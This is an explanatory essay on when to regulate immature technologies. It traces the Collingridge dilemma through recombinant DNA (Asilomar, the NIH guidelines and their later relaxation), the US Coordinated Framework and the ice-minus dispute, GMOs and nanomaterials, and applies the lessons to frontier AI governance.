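# When to write rules for an immature technology: recombinant DNA, GMOs, nanomaterials and frontier AI

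## The timing problem and the three technologies

Regulators sometimes have to decide whether to write rules for a technology before anyone has measured any harm it does. Scientists can describe how something might go wrong, but they have few or no cases to count. Regulators who act then may block useful work because of a guess, but if they wait for evidence, too many people may already depend on the technology for it to change. Governments faced this problem in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. They faced it again with genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in the 1980s and 1990s, and with nanomaterials, whose particles are extremely small, in the 2000s. The latest case is frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI models.

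### The Collingridge dilemma and its author's remedy

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge gave the timing problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

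Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Now everyone can see the harm, but the design is hard to change. According to Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI*, a British Royal Commission did study the risks of motor vehicles in 1906, but it thought the main one was the dust they threw up.

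Control gets harder because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing many things at once. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. Vested interests also build up. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes much of the trouble to the fact that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate, concrete and private, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and shared. The people who gain can therefore organise long before the people who lose have noticed.

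The same article gives good reasons to treat the dilemma as a tendency rather than a law of nature. A new technology can do harm in a familiar way. Regulators know how to control soot, for example, even when it comes from a new industrial process. Engineers have built several layers of protection into aircraft and nuclear plants, whose failures they could not fully predict. Risks that arise in research, before anyone deploys a product, have also proved easier to manage than most. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road, but even then they largely caught up. However, the article acknowledges that catching up works only where the damage is gradual and reversible.

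Writers who cite the dilemma often leave out what Collingridge proposed to do about it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that the literature on responsible innovation cites him often but engages little with the rest of his argument. He had no faith in better forecasting and, following the philosopher Karl Popper, held that nobody can prove a decision right in advance. He also separated risk, where a decision-maker can put probabilities on known outcomes, from ignorance, where she cannot even list the outcomes and so has no expected gain to maximise. He advised preferring the decision that is easiest to correct, meaning that if it is wrong, "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply", does little damage in the meantime and costs little to undo. He regarded this as equivalent to keeping options open, and admitted that it is usually expensive.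 Many small power stations, for example, are easier to abandon than one huge one, but they give up the economies of scale.

Croy's objection concerns that expense. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so the advice to take the most correctable path gives no guidance on how much to spend on correctability. Croy argues that under complete ignorance there is no reason to favour any path, and a random choice would do as well. He ends with a weaker version of the remedy. Most technologies, he says, lie somewhere between ignorance and knowledge, and developers should make sure that at least some of the alternatives they pursue are easy to correct. Liebert and Schmidt worry instead that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously might stop new technologies altogether.

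These are fair objections to the remedy as a guide for engineers, but they seem to apply less to rules. A legislature cannot quantify harms it has never seen, but when it votes on a statute, it can know fairly well what amending it would take, such as a notice from an agency, another vote, or the agreement of a dozen governments.

### Four tests and two kinds of lock-in

A rule that a regulator writes in ignorance is itself a decision, and it may prove too strict or too lax. Collingridge's standard gives four tests for such a rule.

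If the hazard turns out worse than expected, the regulator's ability to tighten the rule depends only partly on its legal power, because an industry may have grown up under the looser version. If the hazard turns out to be small, whether the regulator can loosen the rule depends on who must agree to the change and who has come to like the rule as it is.

It also matters whether a rule produces evidence, because an easy amendment procedure is of little use if nobody learns that the rule is wrong. A total ban can prevent the experience that would show it to be unnecessary, and having no rule may leave nobody with a duty to gather evidence.

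Legislatures are busy and agencies are short of staff, so the outcome often depends on what the law allows when officials do not act. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), its law on releasing GMOs into the environment, requires a company to have an authority's consent before any release, so the company cannot release the organism until the authority decides. Its preamble also calls for the first consent to sell a product to run for a fixed period and then need renewal. Where sellers need no permission, a product can go on sale without any official decision.

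Failing these tests leads to lock-in, in which a rule or an unregulated practice persists after the assumption behind it has proved wrong. Wrong rules, whether too strict or too lax, persist because companies that have paid to comply may not want cheaper rivals, officials have built procedures around the rules, and the public may read any relaxation as carelessness. Unregulated practices persist because, as Collingridge argued, they are too entrenched to change by the time the harm is plain, and the car is the standard example.

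A government that worries only about entrenched practices will legislate early and may be stuck with a bad law, while one that worries only about bad laws will wait and may find a harmful practice hard to change, as happened with the car. Older practices can also get an advantage over new ones. Directive 2001/18/EC exempts organisms made with certain techniques of genetic modification that have a long record of conventional use and safety. This may well be sensible, since a long safety record is evidence, but a new technique has had no chance to build one.

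### What the technologies are and what people feared

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave matching ends and to join pieces from unrelated organisms. They could insert a foreign piece into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome, and the bacterium would copy the foreign piece too. By 1974 researchers had put DNA from a frog and from a fruit fly into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium.

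Much of the worry was about the bacterium used, *E. coli*, because strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Scientists feared that an escaped microbe might resist antibiotics, make toxins or spread genes that cause cancer. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* traces the alarm to Robert Pollack of the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory, who objected to the biochemist Paul Berg's work with genes from a tumour virus. Berg had not planned to put the new molecules into bacteria, but he held off further research with them because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. Many of the people entering the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses as reagents and lacked microbiologists' habits of caution.

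In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or similar self-copying DNA. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider a programme of experiments to evaluate the hazards, and called for an international meeting, which became the 1975 Asilomar Conference. The letter's eleven signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

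The European Union's directive defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been changed in a way that mating or natural recombination would not produce. Recombinant DNA is the classic way to make one. For regulators, the important difference from the research of the 1970s was that crops have to grow outdoors, whereas researchers had meant to keep their microbes inside the laboratory. The directive's preamble states the central fear, that living organisms may reproduce and cross national frontiers, with effects that may be irreversible. Other concerns behind the directive were the movement of genes from GMOs into other organisms, the antibiotic-resistance genes that some GMOs carried, and effects that build up slowly over many releases. The GMO crops that farmers have bought since the mid-1990s mostly resist herbicides or insects, according to the National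 Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016).

Nanomaterials are grouped by size, and have no biology and little chemistry in common. Their particles commonly measure between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) found that tiny size was the only feature the field's various activities shared, and used the plural "nanotechnologies" for that reason. Size matters partly because dividing a gram of material into smaller spheres increases its total surface area in inverse proportion to their diameter. Going from ten micrometres to ten nanometres multiplies the surface area by a thousand. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so a substance that is harmless in lumps might be harmful when inhaled as an ultrafine powder.

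In 2004, that fear rested mostly on a gap in knowledge. A report that year by the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering stressed the immediate need for research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and recommended regulation to control exposure. The British government replied in its *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report* (2005). Unlike a modified bacterium, a nanoparticle does not reproduce, so stopping production stops the supply, but finding and collecting particles that have already escaped is harder.

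### Chronology

The dates of US product decisions below come from Agriculture in the Classroom, a teaching resource, and the 1986 entry comes from the encyclopaedia article *History of genetic engineering*.

| Date | Technology | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Recombinant DNA | Paul Berg publishes his recombinant technique | National Library of Medicine |
| Summer 1973 | Recombinant DNA | Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others put an engineered plasmid with antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli* | National Library of Medicine |
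| 26 July 1974 | Recombinant DNA | *Science* prints the letter asking for a voluntary pause | National Library of Medicine |
| February 1975 | Recombinant DNA | Scientists meet at Asilomar, California | National Library of Medicine |
| July 1976 | Recombinant DNA | The NIH issues its guidelines | National Library of Medicine |
| 1986 | GMOs | The White House science office divides approval of modified plants among three existing agencies | *History of genetic engineering* |
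| 1987 | GMOs | A US National Academy of Sciences paper concludes that organisms made with recombinant DNA pose no unique environmental hazards | National Academies |
| 23 April 1990 | GMOs | The European Community adopts its first directive on deliberate release | European Union |
| 1994 | GMOs | The US Food and Drug Administration concludes that the FlavrSavr tomato is as safe as comparable tomatoes | Agriculture in the Classroom |
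| 1995 | GMOs | The US Environmental Protection Agency approves a crop that makes its own insecticide, a Bt toxin | Agriculture in the Classroom |
| 10 December 1996 | GMOs | The European Commission adopts a review of the 1990 directive | European Union |
| 12 March 2001 | GMOs | Directive 2001/18/EC replaces the 1990 directive | European Union |
| 29 July 2004 | Nanomaterials | The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering publish their report | Royal Society |
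| 2005 | Nanomaterials | The British government publishes its response | HM Government |
| 2015 | GMOs | US regulators approve a modified salmon, the first such animal for food use | Agriculture in the Classroom |
| 17 May 2016 | GMOs | The National Academies report no substantiated evidence that modified crops on sale differ from conventional ones in risk to human health | National Academies |

### Frontier AI and the four strategies

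Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models, and those that qualify one year may be ordinary the next. One model can serve for programming, medical questions and laboratory planning, so its effects depend heavily on what people do with it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes the risks that researchers attribute to AI, which run from lost jobs and biased decisions to biological weapons and human extinction. Some of these are already visible and others are forecasts, while companies and governments are building the models into their work. This is close to the situation Collingridge described. Chesterman concludes that the question for emerging technologies is "not whether to regulate, but when", and some governments already have AI laws in force. People often bring up the older cases in this debate, and calls to pause certain AI research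 parallel the earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering experiments. Vermeer compared AI with genetic engineering and three other technologies and found no perfect analogue, though he thought the genetic engineering model might suit AI that is widely accessible and possibly very dangerous.

Regulators of the three older technologies tried four strategies. For recombinant DNA, the NIH imposed strict provisional rules and relaxed them as experience accumulated. US agencies regulated genetically modified products under existing law as each one appeared. The European Community wrote a dedicated law for GMOs before the main crops reached the market. For nanomaterials, governments mostly set out to collect information before choosing rules.

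## The case for strict provisional rules that are relaxed later

The scientists who wrote the first rules for recombinant DNA expected to relax them later. Soon after the NIH issued its guidelines, Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who helped organise the Asilomar Conference, described the hazards as "conjectural and speculative" in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977). She wrote that the NIH would therefore set containment high at first and change it only on substantial evidence.

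The strategy is to pause the most worrying experiments briefly, restart them under strict containment, and loosen the containment as evidence comes in. The virologist David Baltimore, another of the organisers, explained the pause in *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in the magazine Distillations. He said that he and his colleagues "simply didn't know what was going to hold back recombinant DNA".

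The argument is that overly strict containment is easier to correct than overly loose containment. Researchers lose time and money under rules that are too strict, but the regulator can loosen them, whereas a dangerous microbe that escapes under loose rules would be hard to contain again. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the scientists did not have to think an accident likely. A small chance of a very large catastrophe can be enough to justify precautions.

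Donald Fredrickson, who issued the guidelines as NIH director, points out in his history of the conference, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), that the experiments people feared were the ones that could show whether the fear was justified. A permanent ban would also have prevented accidents, but it would have ruled out these experiments. Strict containment let researchers do most of them and so gather the evidence for relaxing the rules.

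### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg wanted to use the virus to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned instead to join SV40 genes to a plasmid and have *E. coli* copy them, so that she could study how the genes worked. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reconstructs her plan in detail.

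Mertz described the plan that June at a summer course taught by Robert Pollack, who telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Pollack did not want its genes in a gut bacterium. Mertz told Berg she would not continue the project. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted colleagues, and in the autumn he postponed the part of the work that involved bacteria. He also asked Pollack to help organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses.

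About 100 scientists attended that meeting, held at Asilomar in January 1973. There was already some evidence about SV40, because several million people had received early polio vaccine contaminated with it. According to Fredrickson, the available information showed no change in their rate or type of cancer, and the participants found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in humans. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who had worried about the subject more than most, said people left less concerned.

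By then the technique was becoming much easier because Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA. Boyer described what the enzyme could do at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting, in June 1973. Two researchers asked the chairs, Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. They also voted to publish their letter of request, which warned of new plasmids and viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

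The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at MIT for one day in April 1974. Their July 1974 letter asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. Grace reports that they kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it. Nobody had the power to enforce the request, but she found that scientists universally observed it.

### Asilomar and the interim rules

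The second Asilomar meeting opened on 24 February 1975 with about 150 participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists chosen by Berg. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. Baltimore told the participants that if they failed to agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

The participants did not agree easily. A working group on plasmids presented a long classification of experiments with safeguards for each, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried about the group's recommendations "crystallizing into legislation".

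The most useful new idea came from Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, who led a session on designing bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could then restart work without putting every experiment in a high-security building. A group of specialists in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, designed a safer phage overnight.

On the third evening several lawyers spoke. One of them, Roger Dworkin, described how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident, and suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up with authority over their laboratories. According to Fredrickson, this made the audience more eager to settle the matter itself. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and the next morning an overwhelming majority agreed that work should go on with safeguards and that "the pause is over".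 When Berg called for a vote on the whole statement, only four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid method with Boyer.

The next day, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) held its first meeting and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The moratorium had lasted about seven months.

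### How the 1976 guidelines worked

Fredrickson issued the full guidelines on 23 June 1976, without waiting for the environmental review that American law normally required first. He explained in the NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) that dangerous organisms were more likely to escape while there were no rules. The same document acknowledged that confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because there was so little experience to draw on.

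The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier, and Singer stressed that each was there in case the other failed. Physical containment had four levels. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice. P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and rooms kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building so that air flowed inward. P4 required an isolated, maximum-security facility, of which few existed.

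Biological containment had three levels for *E. coli*, all based on the laboratory strain K-12. EK1 was K-12 with standard plasmids or phages. The strain does not usually colonize a healthy gut, although it can survive passing through one. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or its plasmid, for example by making it depend on unusual nutrients or die in bile salts. They also had to show in laboratory tests that no more than about one in a hundred million bacteria would survive outside special conditions. EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates. The NIH director had to certify each EK2 and EK3 system, and by January 1977 he had certified only a few EK2 systems and no EK3 systems.

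The NIH guidelines prohibited some experiments at every containment level. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, deliberately copy genes for potent toxins such as botulinum toxin or snake venom, make plant diseases more virulent, or give microbes drug resistance that might compromise treatment. They also could not release any recombinant organism into the environment, and they needed an exception to grow more than ten litres of one known to make a harmful product. P4 containment and a weakened host might well have contained many of these organisms, but the NIH judged that a failure would be too serious. The British guidelines of the same year prohibited no specific experiment.

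The NIH had no general power over laboratories, so it made compliance a condition of its grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazard of their work and describe their safeguards, and each institution had to set up a biohazard committee to check its facilities. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for the research they funded.

### One experiment from 1976 to 1982

A researcher in 1976 who wanted to find a gene in tissue from an adult monkey might have cut up all the monkey's DNA and inserted the fragments into K-12, a method known as a shotgun experiment. The guidelines treated this as the most hazardous kind of shotgun experiment they permitted, because primate genes might work in humans and primate tissue might contain undetected viruses that infect humans. She would have needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. No EK3 system existed, so she would have had to find a place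 in one of the few P4 laboratories.

The guidelines already let her reduce these requirements within a single project as she learned more. If she used embryonic tissue, which was less likely to contain viruses, she needed only P3 and EK2. If she purified the fragment to 99 per cent before inserting it and showed that it contained no harmful genes, she could drop one step on either scale. Once she had isolated a bacterial clone and shown it was harmless, she could continue at P2 and EK1.

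Changing the guidelines themselves took longer. The NIH had promised to review them at least once a year, but Fredrickson says it did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978. Johnson (1982) writes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, that by then it had become clear that the rules were stricter than necessary and lacked a procedure for changing them. The NIH published proposed revisions in September 1977 and July 1978, held a public hearing, and brought the new version into force on 22 December 1978, loosening the restrictions on *E. coli* experiments in particular.

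It also set the procedure for making changes. Anyone could propose a change, but the proposal had to appear in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The RAC then discussed the proposal and any public comments in open session, and the NIH director decided. A week later the RAC gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists.

In January 1980 the NIH lowered physical containment for many experiments using K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies. Most researchers doing these experiments now had to notify only their local committee. Distillations reports that nearly all experiments were now at the lowest level of concern, which probably included the monkey experiment. In November 1980 the NIH lowered containment for more host organisms and simplified notification again. In July 1981 it exempted work on K-12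 and a few other hosts from the guidelines, so the researcher who had needed a maximum-security laboratory in 1976 could now use an ordinary one.

Some scientists wanted to go further. In April 1981 Baltimore and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group of the RAC disagreed, and its chair, Susan Gottesman, drafted an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH money and required prior review of certain experiments. The RAC chose her version in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3, and the NIH published it in April. (Distillations says that the guidelines had become non-mandatory in 1981, but Johnson, writing at the time, shows that the RAC considered this and rejected it.)

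The first relaxation took two and a half years, while the next three came within 18 months of one another. The amendment procedure surely helped speed up the later changes, but the NIH also had more evidence by then, because researchers had spent those years testing how well K-12 survived and passed on its genes. The promise of annual review achieved little until there was a fixed procedure for deciding on proposals.

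### Why Congress did not legislate

The NIH could make these changes on its own authority because Congress had not passed a law, though it came fairly close. By 1978 members had introduced 16 bills, ranging from a complete moratorium pending a risk assessment to a licensing system for laboratories. Representative Richard Ottinger wanted fines of up to $50,000 and prison for breaking the NIH rules. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an 11-member national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license and regulate research. Four committees held hearings, and one bill in each chamber got through full committee, but Johnson notes that none reached a floor vote.

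The clearest reason the bills failed is that scientists campaigned against them while the feared accidents did not happen. Berg told Congress that controls on scientific inquiry would drive young people out of the field. In February 1978 he drafted a revision of his 1974 letter, reporting that scientists had done more than 250 recombinant DNA studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. He never published it because Kennedy, under pressure from scientists, had withdrawn support for his own bill. Decades later, Berg told Grace that people lost interest in a ban once they saw that the technique could make money. This may well be true too, but it is one participant's recollection.

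A federal law could have made the rules much harder to relax later. To exempt K-12, the NIH needed a notice, a RAC meeting and the director's signature. If Congress had written containment levels into a statute, it would have had to pass another to lower them. Kennedy's commission could presumably have relaxed its own rules, but its non-scientist majority might have moved more slowly than the RAC. The clearest danger of lock-in came from California, where a legislator backed a bill to adopt rules permanently at least as strict as the NIH's. Berg wrote that he was "unalterably opposed" to the bill.

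The failure of the bills also had a disadvantage, because a law could have covered private companies, which the NIH could not reach through its grants. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a bill that would have required companies and other privately funded laboratories only to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on that either.

### Scientists as judges of their own field

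The people who wrote the rules depended on the research for their careers. On the third day of the Asilomar conference, participants received an open letter in which Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, doubted that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". They never formally discussed it. Alexander Capron, a law professor who spoke that evening, said that society should decide how to weigh the risks against the benefits.

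There is good evidence that self-interest affected people's judgement. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack told Grace he would probably have explained away his worries if they had concerned his own work. When Cohen learned that the committee that wrote the 1974 letter included no plasmid experts, he feared that it would single out his area, so he signed the letter.

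Lack of expertise was also a problem. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". He had asked the members of the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted that they had too little experience.

Defenders can reply that outsiders were consulted before the rules became final. In February 1976 the NIH held a public meeting with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. The 1978 revision then added non-biologists to the RAC. I would expect self-interested scientists to write lax rules, but these scientists wrote rules that the NIH later found too strict.

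It is less clear what the participants would have done if the danger had looked serious. Grace doubts whether they would have shut down a large part of their own field because of a shared but unproven sense of risk, since some of them held that nobody should ever restrict science.

### What the agenda left out

The organisers limited the Asilomar meeting to laboratory accidents. They deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, although both worried people at the time. Berg and Baltimore have defended this choice. They think the meeting succeeded because it dealt with scientific questions, and that the same format would not work for a dispute about values, such as the one over stem cells.

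Leaving out weapons did little harm to the rules. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). In June 1982, the RAC considered adding its own ban on weapons work and decided that the treaty already covered the subject.

Commerce is the more serious omission. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the conference considered only the experiments its participants wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. Yet Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Yi shows that Berg knew about it. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and within a few years companies were using recombinant DNA on a scale that the guidelines, with their ten-litre limit, were not written for.

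### Whether the rules were needlessly strict

Watson came to regard the moratorium as a "silly emotional response". The critics had some evidence even in 1975. Anderson and a colleague presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that E. coli K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and the plasmid group's report included similar calculations. Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to absorb this evidence, and that scientists dismissed the hazard only after a meeting at Falmouth in 1977. A slower conference might therefore have produced looser rules.

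Fredrickson also insists that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of accidents, since the participants could not have foreseen it. This is fair, but it does not address the criticism that they overlooked evidence they already had. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better.

She also considers whether the precautions would have been too weak if the danger had been real. The weakened *E. coli* was hardier than its designers believed. In her example, organisms escape about once a month and safety rules halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the rules have halved the problem, but if it destroys civilisation, they have only delayed the disaster by about a month. Strict containment is most useful against harms that are serious but survivable. For anything worse, the case for the strategy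 depends on the list of prohibited experiments.

The rules had one benefit regardless of how hazardous the research was. They forced biochemists in the field to learn safer habits, such as not sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth.

### Cambridge and the private companies

The most determined local response came from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there, and its notice of a public meeting did not mention recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper and called hearings, which began on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci made safety a matter of public health rather than research policy, as it had been at Asilomar. He asked what might come down the sewers of a crowded city, and cities had long had the power to act on public health.

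The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and did not recommend a ban. In 1977 the city passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines compulsory, added some restrictions and prohibited P4 work. Baltimore complained to MIT that the city now forbade research that the NIH allowed. The board's work is the best evidence that lay people would not have stopped the research altogether, although they chose somewhat stricter rules than the scientists had.

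The ordinance also bound companies, for which the NIH guidelines were voluntary. Most companies followed the guidelines anyway, and Grace concludes that they did so more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble. The breach that Yi describes happened at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. But some companies looked for places with lenient rules. Cetus, a Californian company, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville. When the town passed its own rules, Cetus stayed, hoping that nobody would enforce them.

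The biotechnology company Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. In 1980 it chose Cambridge despite the city's stricter rules, because the political fight there was over and neighbouring towns were unpredictable. Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped to revive it. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused an annual review of its permit because it did not want to spend millions of dollars on a site that the city could close a year later. The city agreed to an annual inspection instead.

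Meanwhile the Genetics Institute, another new company, tried Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up after 200 worried residents came to a meeting. Scheffler reports that by 2024, long after the NIH had relaxed its own rules, ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules on recombinant DNA. This complicates the case for provisional rules. Biogen was content with strict rules but not with rules that might change every year, and a company that has built a factory may resist the revisions the strategy depends on.

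### Advocates of strict rules for AI

Some advocates of strict AI rules want a pause first, and others want strict obligations while development continues. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the main objection to both, that a country that restrains its own companies will lose a race to its rivals. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that "a race without guardrails does not build competitive strength" and that it endangers everyone in it.

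His first reason is that a lead in AI does not last. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a government that drops its safeguards gains very little time. He also argues that good rules can help companies because "clear rules reduce uncertainty" for investors. Biogen's choice of Cambridge supports this, though it is a single case. Finally, he warns that without oversight AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, and that competing countries may eventually deploy systems they cannot control.

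Abiri argues for stronger oversight in general and does not propose a moratorium or a licence. His argument supports strict rules at the start, but Singer and Berg also counted on the rules being relaxed later. A government that wanted to copy them would have to decide which AI work needs the equivalent of P4 and what evidence would move it down to P1, and give someone the authority to make that change. Berg also told Grace that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved, but in frontier AI those interests are already large.

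## The case for applying existing law to products as they appear

The NIH guidelines applied to experiments based on the technique researchers used. By the mid-1980s companies wanted to sell drugs, vaccines, crops and microbes made with that technique, and the United States already had laws covering such products. The White House decided to rely on those laws instead of asking Congress for a new one. It set out the plan in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), which federal agencies still follow in updated form.

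The first argument for this approach is that the danger of a technique depends on how it is used, so a regulator who looks only at the technique cannot tell serious cases from minor ones. Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics who has advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explained the reasoning in a June 2025 episode of Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*. She distinguishes a hazard, which is something that can go wrong, from a risk, which also depends on how likely it is to hurt anyone. Genome editing always carries the hazard of changing the wrong gene. That could be very serious in a patient, who will carry the change for life, but it may hardly matter in a familiar organism that never leaves the laboratory.

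The White House office added that the new methods extended older ones, such as selective breeding, and could produce similar or identical products. If a breeder and a genetic engineer produce the same tomato, it is hard to see why only the engineer should need a special licence. Existing laws were also already in force, so they could protect the public sooner than a new statute and give companies more certainty. The office doubted that a single statute could work, because the products had so little in common.

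A special law might also keep in place rules based on the fears of the year Congress passed it, as the recombinant DNA bills of the 1970s could have done had they passed. The White House office cited the gradual loosening of the NIH guidelines as a model for commercial products. It expected agencies to learn which uses needed more control and which needed none, and it did not rule out new legislation if existing laws proved inadequate.

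### The ice-minus dispute

The framework followed a dispute over bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. Some common leaf bacteria make a protein that helps ice crystals form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to apply altered "ice-minus" bacteria, which lacked the protein, to plots of potatoes, tomatoes and beans in northern California.

The 1976 guidelines prohibited any release of this kind. The D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in the dispute, *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), describes how the prohibition weakened. In 1978 the NIH gave its director the power to make exceptions. He suggested that clearer standards for doing so might follow, but they never did. The director approved an outdoor test of modified maize in 1981 and one of tomato and tobacco plants in April 1983, but practical problems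 stopped both. In June 1983 he approved the Berkeley experiment, which would have been the first NIH-approved release to go ahead.

Three environmental groups and two individuals sued that September under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Their case gained support in February 1984, when a congressional subcommittee reported that the RAC's expertise and jurisdiction were too limited for it to judge environmental hazards properly. The subcommittee thought harm was unlikely but could be great, and recommended that approvals stop until the government had set up an interagency review panel.

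On 18 May 1984, a week before the experiment was due to begin, a federal judge blocked it and barred the NIH from approving any other release. In February 1985 the appeals court kept the Berkeley experiment on hold until the NIH had completed a proper environmental assessment, but lifted the wider ban as too broad. The court found that the NIH's review had not been careful enough, but did not find that the bacteria were dangerous.

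The NIH was poorly placed to regulate an industry. Another ruling in June 1985, reported by the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, held that the NIH could review private companies' proposals for releases but did not have to. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had firmer authority. It issued the company Advanced Genetic Sciences a permit under pesticide law to test altered bacteria in the field. Opponents sued again, but in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) the court found that the permit complied with the law. Researchers carried out the first ice-minus field tests in April 1987.

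The White House had formed a working group on the subject in spring 1984, while the Berkeley case was in court. The group published a proposal that December and the final framework in June 1986. The ice-minus cases are good evidence for the framework's main claim, since an agency with an existing licensing power handled the new organism more successfully than the NIH did. But officials had to stretch old categories a long way, classifying a microbe meant to prevent frost damage as a pesticide.

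### How the agencies divided the work

The framework assigned products mainly by their use. Where two agencies had authority over the same product, one usually took the lead.

| Product | Main agency |
|---|---|
| Food, food additives, human medicines, medical devices and animal drugs | FDA |
| Meat and poultry, veterinary vaccines, plants and plant pests | Department of Agriculture (USDA) |
| Microbes used as pesticides | EPA |
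| Most other engineered microbes released into the environment | EPA, with the USDA leading on some agricultural uses |

A single crop could involve all three agencies. For a maize plant that made its own insecticide, the USDA dealt with the field trials, the EPA with the insecticide and the FDA with the food.

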